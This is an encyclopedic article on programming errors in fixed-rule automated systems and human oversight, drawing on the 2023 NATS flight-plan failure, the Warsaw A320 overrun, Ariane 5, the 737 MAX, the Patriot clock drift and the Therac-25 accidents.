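# Programming errors in fixed-rule automated systems and the effect of removing human oversight

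## Fixed-rule systems and how they fail

A fixed-rule system is an automated system whose written instructions and stored settings determine what it does, and which does not change through learning. A central-heating timer is a simple example. If its owner sets it to come on at six each morning and then goes on holiday for a fortnight, it keeps heating the empty house. The timer is working correctly, but its rule makes no allowance for the owner's absence. Much larger fixed-rule systems route share orders, calculate welfare payments, move the control surfaces of aircraft and prepare flight plans for air traffic controllers. A gap in their rules can lose a great deal of money and sometimes kill people.

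A fixed-rule spam filter blocks any message containing a word from a list that somebody typed in. A learning filter instead derives the features that separate spam from other email, using examples that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam". Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, software that runs only on fixed human-programmed rules falls outside the legal definition of AI. However, some expert systems count as AI in the EU even though they never learned from data, such as early medical programs that reasoned from rules supplied by doctors.

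Anyone with access to a fixed-rule system can, at least in principle, read its rules, and the same input in the same state always gives the same output. (A system that keeps learning in use may later treat the same input differently.) A fixed-rule system can still behave unexpectedly, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of its possible states. A state is everything the program has in memory at a given moment. In *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, the safety engineer Leveson puts the number of possible states at about 10<sup>40</sup> for her model of one airliner collision-avoidance system.

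Fixed-rule systems can fail because of unexpected inputs, timing, or interactions between components. In *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence*, Prokop (2022) collected 24 software incidents for NASA, most of them in aerospace. In one, a squadron of F-22 fighters lost navigation and communication on crossing the 180th meridian because the software could not handle the longitude. The fighters had to follow their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six accidents between 1985 and 1987, and some of the errors behind them depended on how fast the operator entered the settings. Failures can also occur when every component meets its specification. Leveson gives the example of an aircraft whose stall warning could come late if the flaps were moving.

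### From a mistake to harm

A programming error is any mistake in the instructions that people give to a fixed-rule system. It is a specification error if the program does what its designers asked for but the request was wrong or incomplete, and a coding error if the program doesn't follow the specification. Either kind can remain in a running system for years without effect, and is called a latent error until the conditions that trigger it occur.

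*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard account of how a programming mistake can lead to harm. A person makes a mistake that leaves a latent error in the program. Some input or condition then triggers the error and produces a wrong value inside the program. If the wrong value reaches the program's output, whatever depends on that output receives bad data or none, and harm may follow. Many of these sequences stop early by luck, because the program overwrites the bad value or never uses it. The paper calls the flaw in the program a "fault" and reserves "error" for the wrong internal value, although in ordinary usage the flaw is the error.

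One that ran to the end began on 28 August 2023 at NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the UK. NATS has a program that takes each incoming flight plan and extracts the part of the route lying in UK airspace. That morning it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, to which Eurocontrol, the body that distributes flight plans in Europe, had routinely added extra waypoints. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces what the program did:

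1. It found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace.
2. It searched for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan, and correctly rejected two candidates that Eurocontrol had added.
3. It came to Deauville in France, code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake, North Dakota, which has the same code.
4. It now had a flight that left UK airspace long before entering it. The program's response to an impossible result was to disconnect itself, so that no corrupt data reached controllers.
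5. The backup computer took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too.

All this took about 20 seconds. The disruption affected over 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

A NATS design document covered duplicate waypoint names, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that logic when writing the code. The program went into service in 2018 and handled over 15 million flight plans without trouble, partly because a plan had to meet six separate conditions at once to trigger the error, by NATS's count. Tests in June 2024 revealed another reason. The 2018 version had a second check that would have detected that the route made no sense, passed that one plan to a person and carried on with the rest. A rewrite in 2021 left out this check, so the original omission could then cause a shutdown.

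People can intervene at every step in this chain. Careful design methods prevent some mistakes, and reviews and tests remove some of the remaining errors before release. Once a latent error is in service, engineers can still find it before it causes a failure, or prevent the conditions that trigger it. Boeing's 787 is an example. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2015), warned that a 787 left powered continuously for 248 days could lose all its alternating-current electrical power, because a software counter in the generator control units would overflow. (The figure fits a counter that ticks a hundred times a second and can hold 2<sup>31</sup> ticks, which fills up after 248.6 days.) Boeing had found the problem in laboratory testing, according to HeraldNet's *FAA says software problem with Boeing 787s could be catastrophic*. The FAA first ordered airlines to switch the power off periodically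 so that the counter never filled, which left the error in place. New software came later, according to FlightGlobal's *Software update to address 787 AC power glitch*.

If the trigger does arrive, a further check can still catch the bad value before it spreads, as the lost 2018 check would have done. This is hardest when the program keeps running and produces plausible wrong answers, because a simple watchdog timer detects only that a program has stopped. About 88 per cent of the incidents that Prokop collected involved programs that kept running in this way. The sample is small and consists of failures bad enough to attract attention, so it is weak evidence of how often programs in general fail like this.

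In the last stage of a failure, the system's output causes harm unless safeguards prevent or limit it. NATS had four hours of stored flight data, staff who could enter flight plans by hand, and the power to restrict departures. Passengers were stranded, but no safety incident resulted. Other systems rely on hard limits, which are automatic blocks that operators cannot override, or on staged rollouts, in which engineers release a change to a few machines first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong.

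### Why a spare copy may not help

Engineers have long protected machinery against wear by adding a spare. If two pumps each have a one in a thousand chance of breaking down on a given day, and they break down independently, the chance of losing both that day is one in a million. A spare computer does not give this protection against a programming error if it runs the same program and receives the same input as the first. If the input that triggers the error turns up on one day in a thousand, both computers fail together, so the chance of losing both on a given day is still one in a thousand.

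In a common-cause failure, one error defeats several copies or safeguards at once because they share it. NATS had put its two flight-plan computers in separate rooms with separate power supplies and data feeds, but they ran identical software. NATS and its supplier told the UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel that the backup was mainly for hardware failures, and it was a sensible design for those. The Boeing 787 had four generator control units, and all four would have shut down together after 248 days of power, "regardless of flight phase", according to the FAA, quoted in IndustryWeek's *FAA Warns Boeing 787 Bug Could Shut Aircraft Power*.

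Identical copies can still help with some programming errors. Some errors need a rare combination of internal state and incoming requests, and Avižienis and colleagues note that a system can get past these by going back to an earlier saved state and trying again. For an error that the same input triggers every time, they see no substitute for a second program designed and written separately by other people, which is expensive. NATS has such programs for radio and radar but not for flight plans, and neither NATS nor its supplier knew of any air traffic organisation that had one for flight plans.

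Small inaccuracies can build up in a program that runs for a long time, with an effect similar to wear in a machine. In 1991, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud because a rounding error in its clock conversion grew with every hour of operation. Restarting such a program clears the accumulated error but does not fix the flaw, so the error builds up again.

A program with a wrong rule repeats the error in every case that meets the rule's conditions until somebody notices, whereas a clerk who misreads a form gets one case wrong and the next clerk may well get a similar one right. At the National Cancer Institute in Panama City, treatment-planning software could calculate double the proper radiation dose depending on whether the operator had drawn the treatment area clockwise or anticlockwise. Prokop reports 15 deaths and many injuries over a series of treatments. One correction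 to the program puts every later case right, which no amount of retraining does for clerks, but it doesn't fix the cases already decided.

### Verification and validation

Engineers check a program in two ways that are easily confused. Verification compares the program with its specification, and validation checks whether the specification describes what people need. The heating timer would pass verification on every day of the holiday because it would still be following its specification.

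Leveson describes two failures in military aircraft. Designers programmed one aircraft's computer to keep the load balanced by releasing bombs and empty fuel tanks in the right order. It did this even when the plane was upside down, so whatever it released dented the wing and rolled off. An F-16's computer raised the landing gear on a test pilot's command while the aircraft was standing on the runway, because nobody had specified that it should first check for weight on the wheels. More thorough verification would not have prevented either failure, because both programs matched their specifications. Leveson traces almost all software-related accidents to flawed specifications like these.

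The two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel treats the duplicate waypoint as something that NATS specified and the supplier failed to code. But according to NATS, the formal requirement was only that the system should work out the UK part of a route from its entry and exit points. The detailed steps were in a separate guide, and NATS had not turned all of them into separate requirements. A tester working from the formal list might have had no reason to try two places with the same name.

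### Where people come in

A person is in the loop when an action needs their approval before it takes effect, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first arrangement to a gate and the second to a switch. If the person does nothing, the action goes ahead only when they are on the loop. The distinction concerns only this default, so it applies to any automated decision, although the paper is about AI systems.

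This is not quite the same as the degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out the action. On one influential scale, the computer acts at level 5 only if a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. If the person is away and doesn't respond, a level 5 system does nothing, but a level 6 system goes ahead when the time runs out.

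A system is fully automatic when nobody approves its actions and nobody can stop them in time, even if someone is present. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking, which is over before the driver could correct it. The braking happens at machine speed, which means faster than a person can notice, understand and stop it. People can still set limits beforehand or review results afterwards. The share of decisions they overturn on review is the reversal rate. A formal approval step does not guarantee a real check, because someone who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but contributes very little. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it against other evidence, makes this more likely.

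An organisation can stop having people approve each decision, watch the running system, or write and maintain its rules. These are separate choices and can have very different results, as they did at NATS. NATS had good reason to stop having people approve each flight plan. The program handled around 800 plans an hour at busy times, while staff could process about 60 by hand. NATS estimated that matching even 80 per cent of the program's capacity by hand would require some 200 extra staff on the roster in the busiest seven months and would lead to more errors.

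Human oversight was weaker than it appeared. Engineers on site received the alarm at once, but it was a bank holiday and the specialist for that system was on call at home, an hour and a half away. Meanwhile, two programs were stuck in a loop, although both were working as designed. The message switch kept the faulty plan at the front of its queue and resent it until it received confirmation that processing was complete, but the flight-plan program shut down each time before it could send confirmation. NATS's engineers knew each system well but not the connection between them, and they did not call the supplier for more than four hours. The supplier's engineers then found the answer in about half an hour.

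The supplier rewrote the program in 2021, and the check that would have caught the plan was lost in the rewrite. Nobody at NATS had known the check existed. The regulator did not audit the change because it thought the change was unlikely to introduce significant safety risks.

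## Errors in the specification

A specification has to describe the world in terms of things a computer can measure. An aircraft's computers cannot directly detect that the aircraft has landed, so the designers choose measurements that indicate a landing, such as the load on the wheels. If the aircraft lands in a way that doesn't produce those measurements, the program can follow its specification exactly and still do the wrong thing.

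### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. The aircraft's ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings to put its weight onto its wheels. They would extend only if a load of at least 6,300 kg compressed the shock absorber on each of the two main landing-gear legs, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft, worked only with both shock absorbers compressed. These conditions guard against spoilers or reversers deploying in flight, which can cause a crash.

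*Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) reconstructs the landing second by second. Other crews had reported wind shear (a sudden change of wind) on the approach, so the pilots flew about 20 knots faster than usual, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. A passing weather front had also given them a strong tailwind. They banked slightly to the right against the crosswind, and the right main landing gear touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway.

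At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight, and the left leg did not compress for another nine seconds. The wheel-speed condition was not met either, because it also applied to both legs and the tyres were probably skimming on water from the start. The pilots selected full reverse thrust four seconds after the first touchdown, but the reversers did not deploy. The left leg compressed when the aircraft was 1,525 metres along the runway. The spoilers and reversers then deployed, and the wheel brakes, which had their own wheel-speed condition, began to work about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the end and caught fire. The captain in the right-hand seat and one passenger died.

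The aircraft would have needed about 310 metres more to stop. It had travelled 755 metres from the first touchdown before the left leg compressed. If it had braked from the first touchdown at the average deceleration it later achieved, it would have stopped roughly 200 metres before the end of the runway.

The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause. The pilots had switched off their weather radar, had not reacted to a display that showed a tailwind well over the 10-knot limit, and had continued the landing when they could still have climbed away and tried again. The commission considered that the aircraft's design had affected the crew's actions, as had a manual that gave no method for calculating the extra landing distance at the higher speed. It found that the crew had no way to override the conditions, even in an emergency,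 and recommended that Airbus look into providing one. An override would have helped at Warsaw, but it would also let a crew deploy the spoilers or reversers in the air by mistake.

### Ariane 5, 1996

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. It carried two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. Both ran the same software, reused almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4.

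That software included a function for aligning the units before launch. On Ariane 4 the function went on running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the crew on the ground could restart it without a new alignment lasting 45 minutes or more. Ariane 4 had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and had no use for it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the report of the official inquiry board, describes what followed:

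1. The alignment function calculated a value that depended on horizontal speed. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value grew much larger than it ever had on the older rocket.
2. The program tried to convert the value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, a format that can hold nothing above 32,767. The conversion failed.
3. The backup unit shut itself down. The active unit failed in the same way less than a tenth of a second later.
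4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data as it failed, and the rocket's main computer treated this as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart, and its self-destruct system fired.

Engineers had examined the conversions and found seven variables that could cause this kind of failure. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, both to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent and because they had reasoned that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. For Ariane 4 this was true of the value that later overflowed. Nobody checked it against Ariane 5's flight path, which the project's partners had jointly agreed to leave out of the units' specification. Lions concludes that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would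 have exposed the problem.

The shutdown was also part of the specification. The supplier was told to stop the processor after any exception, meaning any operation the program could not complete normally. Like the backup at NATS, the rule suited random hardware faults, but on Ariane 5 it switched off two computers that had no physical fault. The inquiry board recommended that such units never stop sending their best estimate, and that the alignment function stop at lift-off.

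### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise further when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). If a sensor showed a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

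On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. The pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on their control columns, but five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again because the sensor still showed a high angle. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. MCAS again activated repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

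In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, pilots would notice and begin to respond within about three seconds, by pulling back on the column, trimming the nose up and, if necessary, switching off the electric trim. Boeing therefore rated the failure as "major" in normal flight, two grades below "catastrophic", and a function with that rating could rely on a single sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the tail, without simulating the sensor fault that might cause the movement. In both accidents, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree, so the crews had to interpret several alarms at once. The Lion Air crew also had no description of MCAS in their manual.

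MCAS worked as Boeing had specified, but a related warning did not. The 737 MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle sensors disagreed. Because of a software mistake, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and planned to correct it in a later update. After the accidents, Boeing changed the MCAS specification so that the system compares both sensors and activates only once for each high-angle event.

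### How often the specification is at fault

*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* (Prokop) is the largest collection of such cases, covering 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. Two NASA teams spent two years searching mission archives, aviation reports, books, journals and websites. They included every case they found with credible references in which software behaved unexpectedly and, with hindsight, different software might have led to a better outcome. About 90 per cent of the incidents come from aerospace, and 31 involve spacecraft.

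The software gave wrong output in 85 per cent of the incidents and went silent in the other 15 per cent. Prokop judged that a reboot would have cleared the problem in only four cases, or about 7 per cent. Three of these were among the eight silent failures, and the fourth was the Patriot battery with the drifting clock. In 58 per cent of incidents the error was in the program's logic. Wrong stored data accounted for 16 per cent, unexpected sensor readings for 15 per cent and operators' commands for 11 per cent.

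Engineers could have averted 40 per cent of the incidents by adding code that the program lacked. Tests that exercise only the existing code cannot reveal such omissions. Ordinary programming mistakes were much less common, at 16 per cent in the paper's abstract and 18 per cent in its results. The table of incidents marks 10 of the 55 as such mistakes, which agrees with the higher figure.

Like the 24 incidents in Prokop's smaller collection, these are notable cases, not a random sample. The list leaves out errors that engineers caught in time and most that caused only minor trouble. It is also missing some accidents. It omits Warsaw but includes the 2012 crash of a Russian Tu-204, in which a soft touchdown again failed to meet an aircraft's conditions for reverse thrust. It contains no benefit systems, where a bad rule, such as one that averages a person's yearly income, can produce thousands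 of wrong decisions without a crash.

Many of the classifications are also matters of judgement, as Prokop acknowledges. An earlier version, *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023), covered 47 incidents and attributed 30 per cent of them to missing code. For that share to reach 40 per cent of 55 incidents in the later version, all eight additional incidents would have to involve missing code, unless some of the older ones were also replaced or reclassified. The later version counts the 737 MAX accidents among the 16 per cent of "unknown-unknowns", which nobody could have discovered beforehand with reasonable effort. This is hard to accept, because angle sensors were known to fail and Boeing had already analysed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake.

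In 1993 Robyn Lutz published a study of 387 software errors that engineers had found before launch, during the final stages of testing for Voyager and Galileo, NASA's missions to the outer planets. Studying these errors avoids the problem of looking only at famous disasters. Lutz classed 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors as safety-related because they could have had serious or catastrophic effects. For each error she asked what was wrong with the program, what human mistake had led to it, and what weakness in the project had made that mistake likely.

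Functions that existed but behaved wrongly accounted for 52 per cent of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo, according to a summary of the paper *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017). Other errors were missing operations (often a check that incoming data were reasonable), wrong values in a condition or limit, and faulty connections with the rest of the spacecraft. Poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers, caused the overwhelming majority of the faulty connections. The main human cause of the other kinds of error was misunderstanding the requirements, which state what the software must do and make up its specification. In nearly half of these misunderstandings, a requirement was missing.

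Lutz also found that safety-related errors tended to originate in the requirements, while other errors came more often from the later design work. Because she studied both groups in the same projects and by the same method, this is better evidence than a list of accidents. However, it covers only two projects and only errors that had survived until late testing. Programmers usually find simple coding errors earlier, when they test each part on its own, so a late sample probably overrepresents specification errors.

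### The dispute over hindsight

Lutz's study is one of the main supports for Leveson's much broader claim that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed specifications. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examines five losses, including Ariane 5. One of the clearest examples is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Engineers knew that the touchdown sensors in the lander's legs gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention it. The lander was most likely lost because the program treated this signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

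Leveson says that the software operated as required in all five losses except perhaps one, in which an engineer had mistyped a constant. But the same paper contains evidence that Mars Climate Orbiter may have been a second exception. The spacecraft was lost because a ground program supplied thruster data in English units instead of metric ones. According to its developers, the specification required metric units, and programmers left out the conversion when they inserted a new equation into old code. If so, the mistake was a coding error. According to another account in the paper, nobody had specified the units, which would make it a specification error.

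Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software Failures*, object to the way investigators blame accidents on requirements. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always write a requirement that would have prevented it. If the investigator then assumes that the engineers missed this requirement, because they would otherwise have dealt with the problem, almost any accident can be blamed on the requirements. Prokop's test for missing code has the same weakness, because it is based on whether extra code could have averted an incident that has already happened. Prokop acknowledges this problem when discussing the F-22 fighters that lost their navigation over the Pacific. She doubts that anyone would have written a requirement about crossing the date line, and suggests that a realistic test flight might have been a better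 way to find the error.

Johnson and Holloway's own example is a Boeing 717 that lost power in its right engine after taking off from Launceston, Australia, in 2002. Both channels of the engine's electronic controller had failed. In one, bits in an unused part of the memory had changed, and the software treated this as a fault. An investigator could call that a missing requirement to tolerate changed bits. But the other channel had cracked solder joints, and both channels used the same type of resistor, which stressed the joints as it heated and cooled. Earlier intermittent faults had not always triggered a maintenance warning. About three weeks later, the same aircraft's left engine lost power in a similar way. The manufacturer changed the circuit boards, the software and the inspection procedures. A better requirement for the memory alone would not have fixed the cracked joints.

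This example shows that a focus on requirements can distract investigators from other causes. It is weaker evidence against Leveson's claim, since it is a single case and much of the trouble was in the hardware, as the paper concedes. The surveys that Johnson and Holloway compare are stronger evidence. One study of over 1,000 bug reports from embedded systems traced 24 per cent to requirements, while an earlier study of over 16,000 bug reports from US government projects traced only 8 per cent. Johnson and Holloway attribute the gap to how the studies classified bugs, since the first used nine broad categories and the second used several dozen narrow ones.

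However, requirements errors could cause a small share of all bugs and still cause most of the dangerous ones, which is the pattern Lutz found. Another survey in the same paper is closer to Leveson's subject because it covers incidents rather than bug reports. Britain's Health and Safety Executive reviewed incidents involving industrial control systems and attributed 40 per cent to requirements, 26 per cent to hardware failures and 11 per cent to software bugs. That is far from "almost all", but requirements problems outnumbered software bugs by more than three to one. If the investigators' categories were sound, this supports Leveson's view that the specification is a more common source of danger than software bugs.

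Experts disagree even about Ariane 5, one of the most thoroughly documented software failures. Prokop classifies it as a programming mistake, an unprotected conversion, while Leveson and Lions attribute it to errors of specification and design. Prokop also records that the loss did not involve missing code, although protecting the conversion would have meant adding some. Under the definitions used here, it was a specification error, because the programmers were not required to allow for Ariane 5's speed and the units shut down as instructed. But a programmer could have prevented the loss by routinely protecting every conversion, and an engineer could have prevented it by including the flight path in the specification and testing against it. Identifying what would have prevented the accident therefore does not settle which kind of error it was.

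One way to limit hindsight bias is to ask what people knew at the time. The Ariane partners had the new rocket's flight path and agreed to leave it out of the specification. Engineers on Mars Polar Lander knew about the false signals from the legs, and Boeing knew that MCAS depended on one sensor. In each case, somebody already had a specific fact that the specification or the safety analysis failed to take into account. Other requirements become clear only in use. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, argue that engineers on complex systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after deployment, however good their early work was. Warsaw is harder to classify. Wet runways and crosswinds are routine, and designers could have foreseen a landing on one leg, but this landing was also unusually fast and had a tailwind well over the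 aircraft's limit, so it fell outside the conditions in which the A320 was supposed to land.

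## Errors in the code

Some accidents come from coding errors. The errors that remain once a system is in use often appear only under conditions that no test included. The errors described here involve rounding, overflow (when a number becomes too large for the space set aside for it) and race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous processes finishes first.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

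On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A Patriot air-defence battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire because its computer was searching for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report to Congress by the US General Accounting Office, traces the failure to the way the computer handled time.

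When the Patriot's radar detected an object that resembled a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. It then examined only a small region around that point, called the range gate. Finding the object inside the gate confirmed that it was a Scud. If the gate was in the wrong place, the computer lost the target.

The Patriot computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is a fraction that never ends (0.000110011001100...), just as one third never ends in decimal. The computer, a 1970s design, did its arithmetic in 24-bit registers, so it had to cut the fraction short. *The Patriot Missile Failure* (Arnold, 2000) calculates that the stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. The converted time therefore fell behind by that many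 seconds with every tick. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3,600,000 times (100 × 60 × 60 × 10), which puts the converted time about 0.34 seconds behind.

Published accounts agree on this timing error but differ on how far it moved the range gate, because they assume different speeds for the Scud. GAO's table of errors gives 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. The main text of the same report gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, and Arnold uses the same speed. At that speed, the shift is about 575 metres.

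| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift at 2,000 m/s | Shift at 1,676 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 m | 6 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 m | 46 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 m | 115 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 m | 276 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 m | 575 m |

The battery at Dhahran would have lost the Scud at either speed. Israeli data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours, and the Army's Patriot Project Office said that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so tracking would fail after about 20 hours, and the battery had been running for about 100 hours.

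The slow clock does not fully explain the failure, however. Skeel points out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if both times are behind by the same amount, the difference between them is still almost exactly right. For example, if two pulses arrive after 100 hours, at 360,000 and 360,001 seconds, the old conversion turns these times into about 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567, which are still one second apart.

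The error stopped cancelling out when programmers tried to improve the conversion. They modified the software several times during the Gulf conflict to handle fast ballistic missiles, and one of these changes added a more accurate routine for converting the time. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer could then subtract a time converted the old way for one pulse from an accurate time for the next. In the example above, it would calculate an interval of 360,001 − 359,999.6567 = 1.3433 seconds and place the range gate a third of a second too far along the Scud's path.

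The original rounding was reasonable for the Patriot's original role. Its designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to move to a new site every few hours. Even if the errors had not cancelled, the gate would have been only about 9 metres off for such an aircraft after four hours of running. The incomplete change was the clearer coding error, and it made a previously harmless inaccuracy dangerous.

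The Army knew about the drift two weeks before the attack, from Israeli data that the Patriot Project Office received on 11 February. The data came from recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their Patriots. US commanders had decided not to use recorders because they thought these might shut the system down. Officials assumed that other users were not running their batteries for eight hours or more at a time, but they still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. They did not use the data to calculate how long a battery could run before it became useless. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long that was.

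The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. In the meantime, crews could have kept the error small by restarting the computer every few hours, but nobody told them they needed to. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero.

With a correct clock, the battery could have fired, but it might still have missed. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed target for only about 9 per cent of Patriot launches in the war. The Army had not collected the data needed to establish the success rate.

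### The Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which installed 11 of them in the United States and Canada. It could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, the machine fired an electron beam at a target, and a filter evened out and greatly weakened the resulting X-rays. This beam was about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment, which magnets spread over a safe area. The equipment for both modes was on a turntable, which also had a third position, used only for lining up the patient, that placed a mirror in the beam's path. The main danger was that the strong beam might come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

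One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the code of an older machine, the Therac-6. Several tasks ran concurrently and communicated through shared memory. The program did little to stop one task from changing a value while another was still using it, so race conditions were possible.

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing an electron treatment. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstruct the race from AECL's own description of the software:

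1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and moved down to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The program recorded that data entry was complete.
2. The data-entry routine loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons, and returned to the command line before the eight seconds were over.
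4. The routine should have detected this edit while it was setting the magnets. But it checked for edits only while a certain marker was on, and it switched the marker off after its first short delay instead of after the last magnet.
5. A separate task did read the new entry and moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The program had no check that the turntable matched the beam settings.

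The screen showed the corrected prescription and the words "beam ready". The doctor had prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggest that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. The machine then paused and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading far below the prescribed dose. The hospital had no manual that explained the message. The operator was used to harmless pauses (a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days), so she pressed "P" to proceed, which fired the beam again. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The patient died from complications of the overdose five months later.

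AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. One of them reportedly told the hospital that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. On 11 April, four days after the machine went back into service, the same operator made the same correction and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could reproduce the malfunction, which took him some practice because the edits had to be typed quickly. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him this. The operator typed quickly because she had done the job for some time, so her experience had made the accident more likely.

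A different coding error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987. During set-up, one routine ran several hundred times while it waited for other parts of the machine to be ready. Each time, it added one to a variable. If the variable was not zero, the program checked the position of the turntable. But the variable occupied a single byte, which can hold only values from 0 to 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. This was an overflow, like the one in the Boeing 787's generator control units, but it happened within a single set-up instead of after 248 days.

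The operator in Yakima had turned the turntable to the mirror position to line up the patient, and then gave the "set" command just as the variable returned to zero. The program did not detect that the mirror was still in the way and turned on the full beam. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications of the overdose. AECL corrected the error by setting the variable to a fixed non-zero value each time instead of adding one.

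Nobody has established which errors caused the first three of the six accidents. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought the counter had probably also caused the July 1985 accident in Hamilton, Ontario. AECL had attributed that accident to a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It redesigned the switch mechanism and told hospitals that the changes had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude". Staff in Yakima later cited this claim to explain why they had not suspected the machine when an earlier patient developed burns in December 1985.

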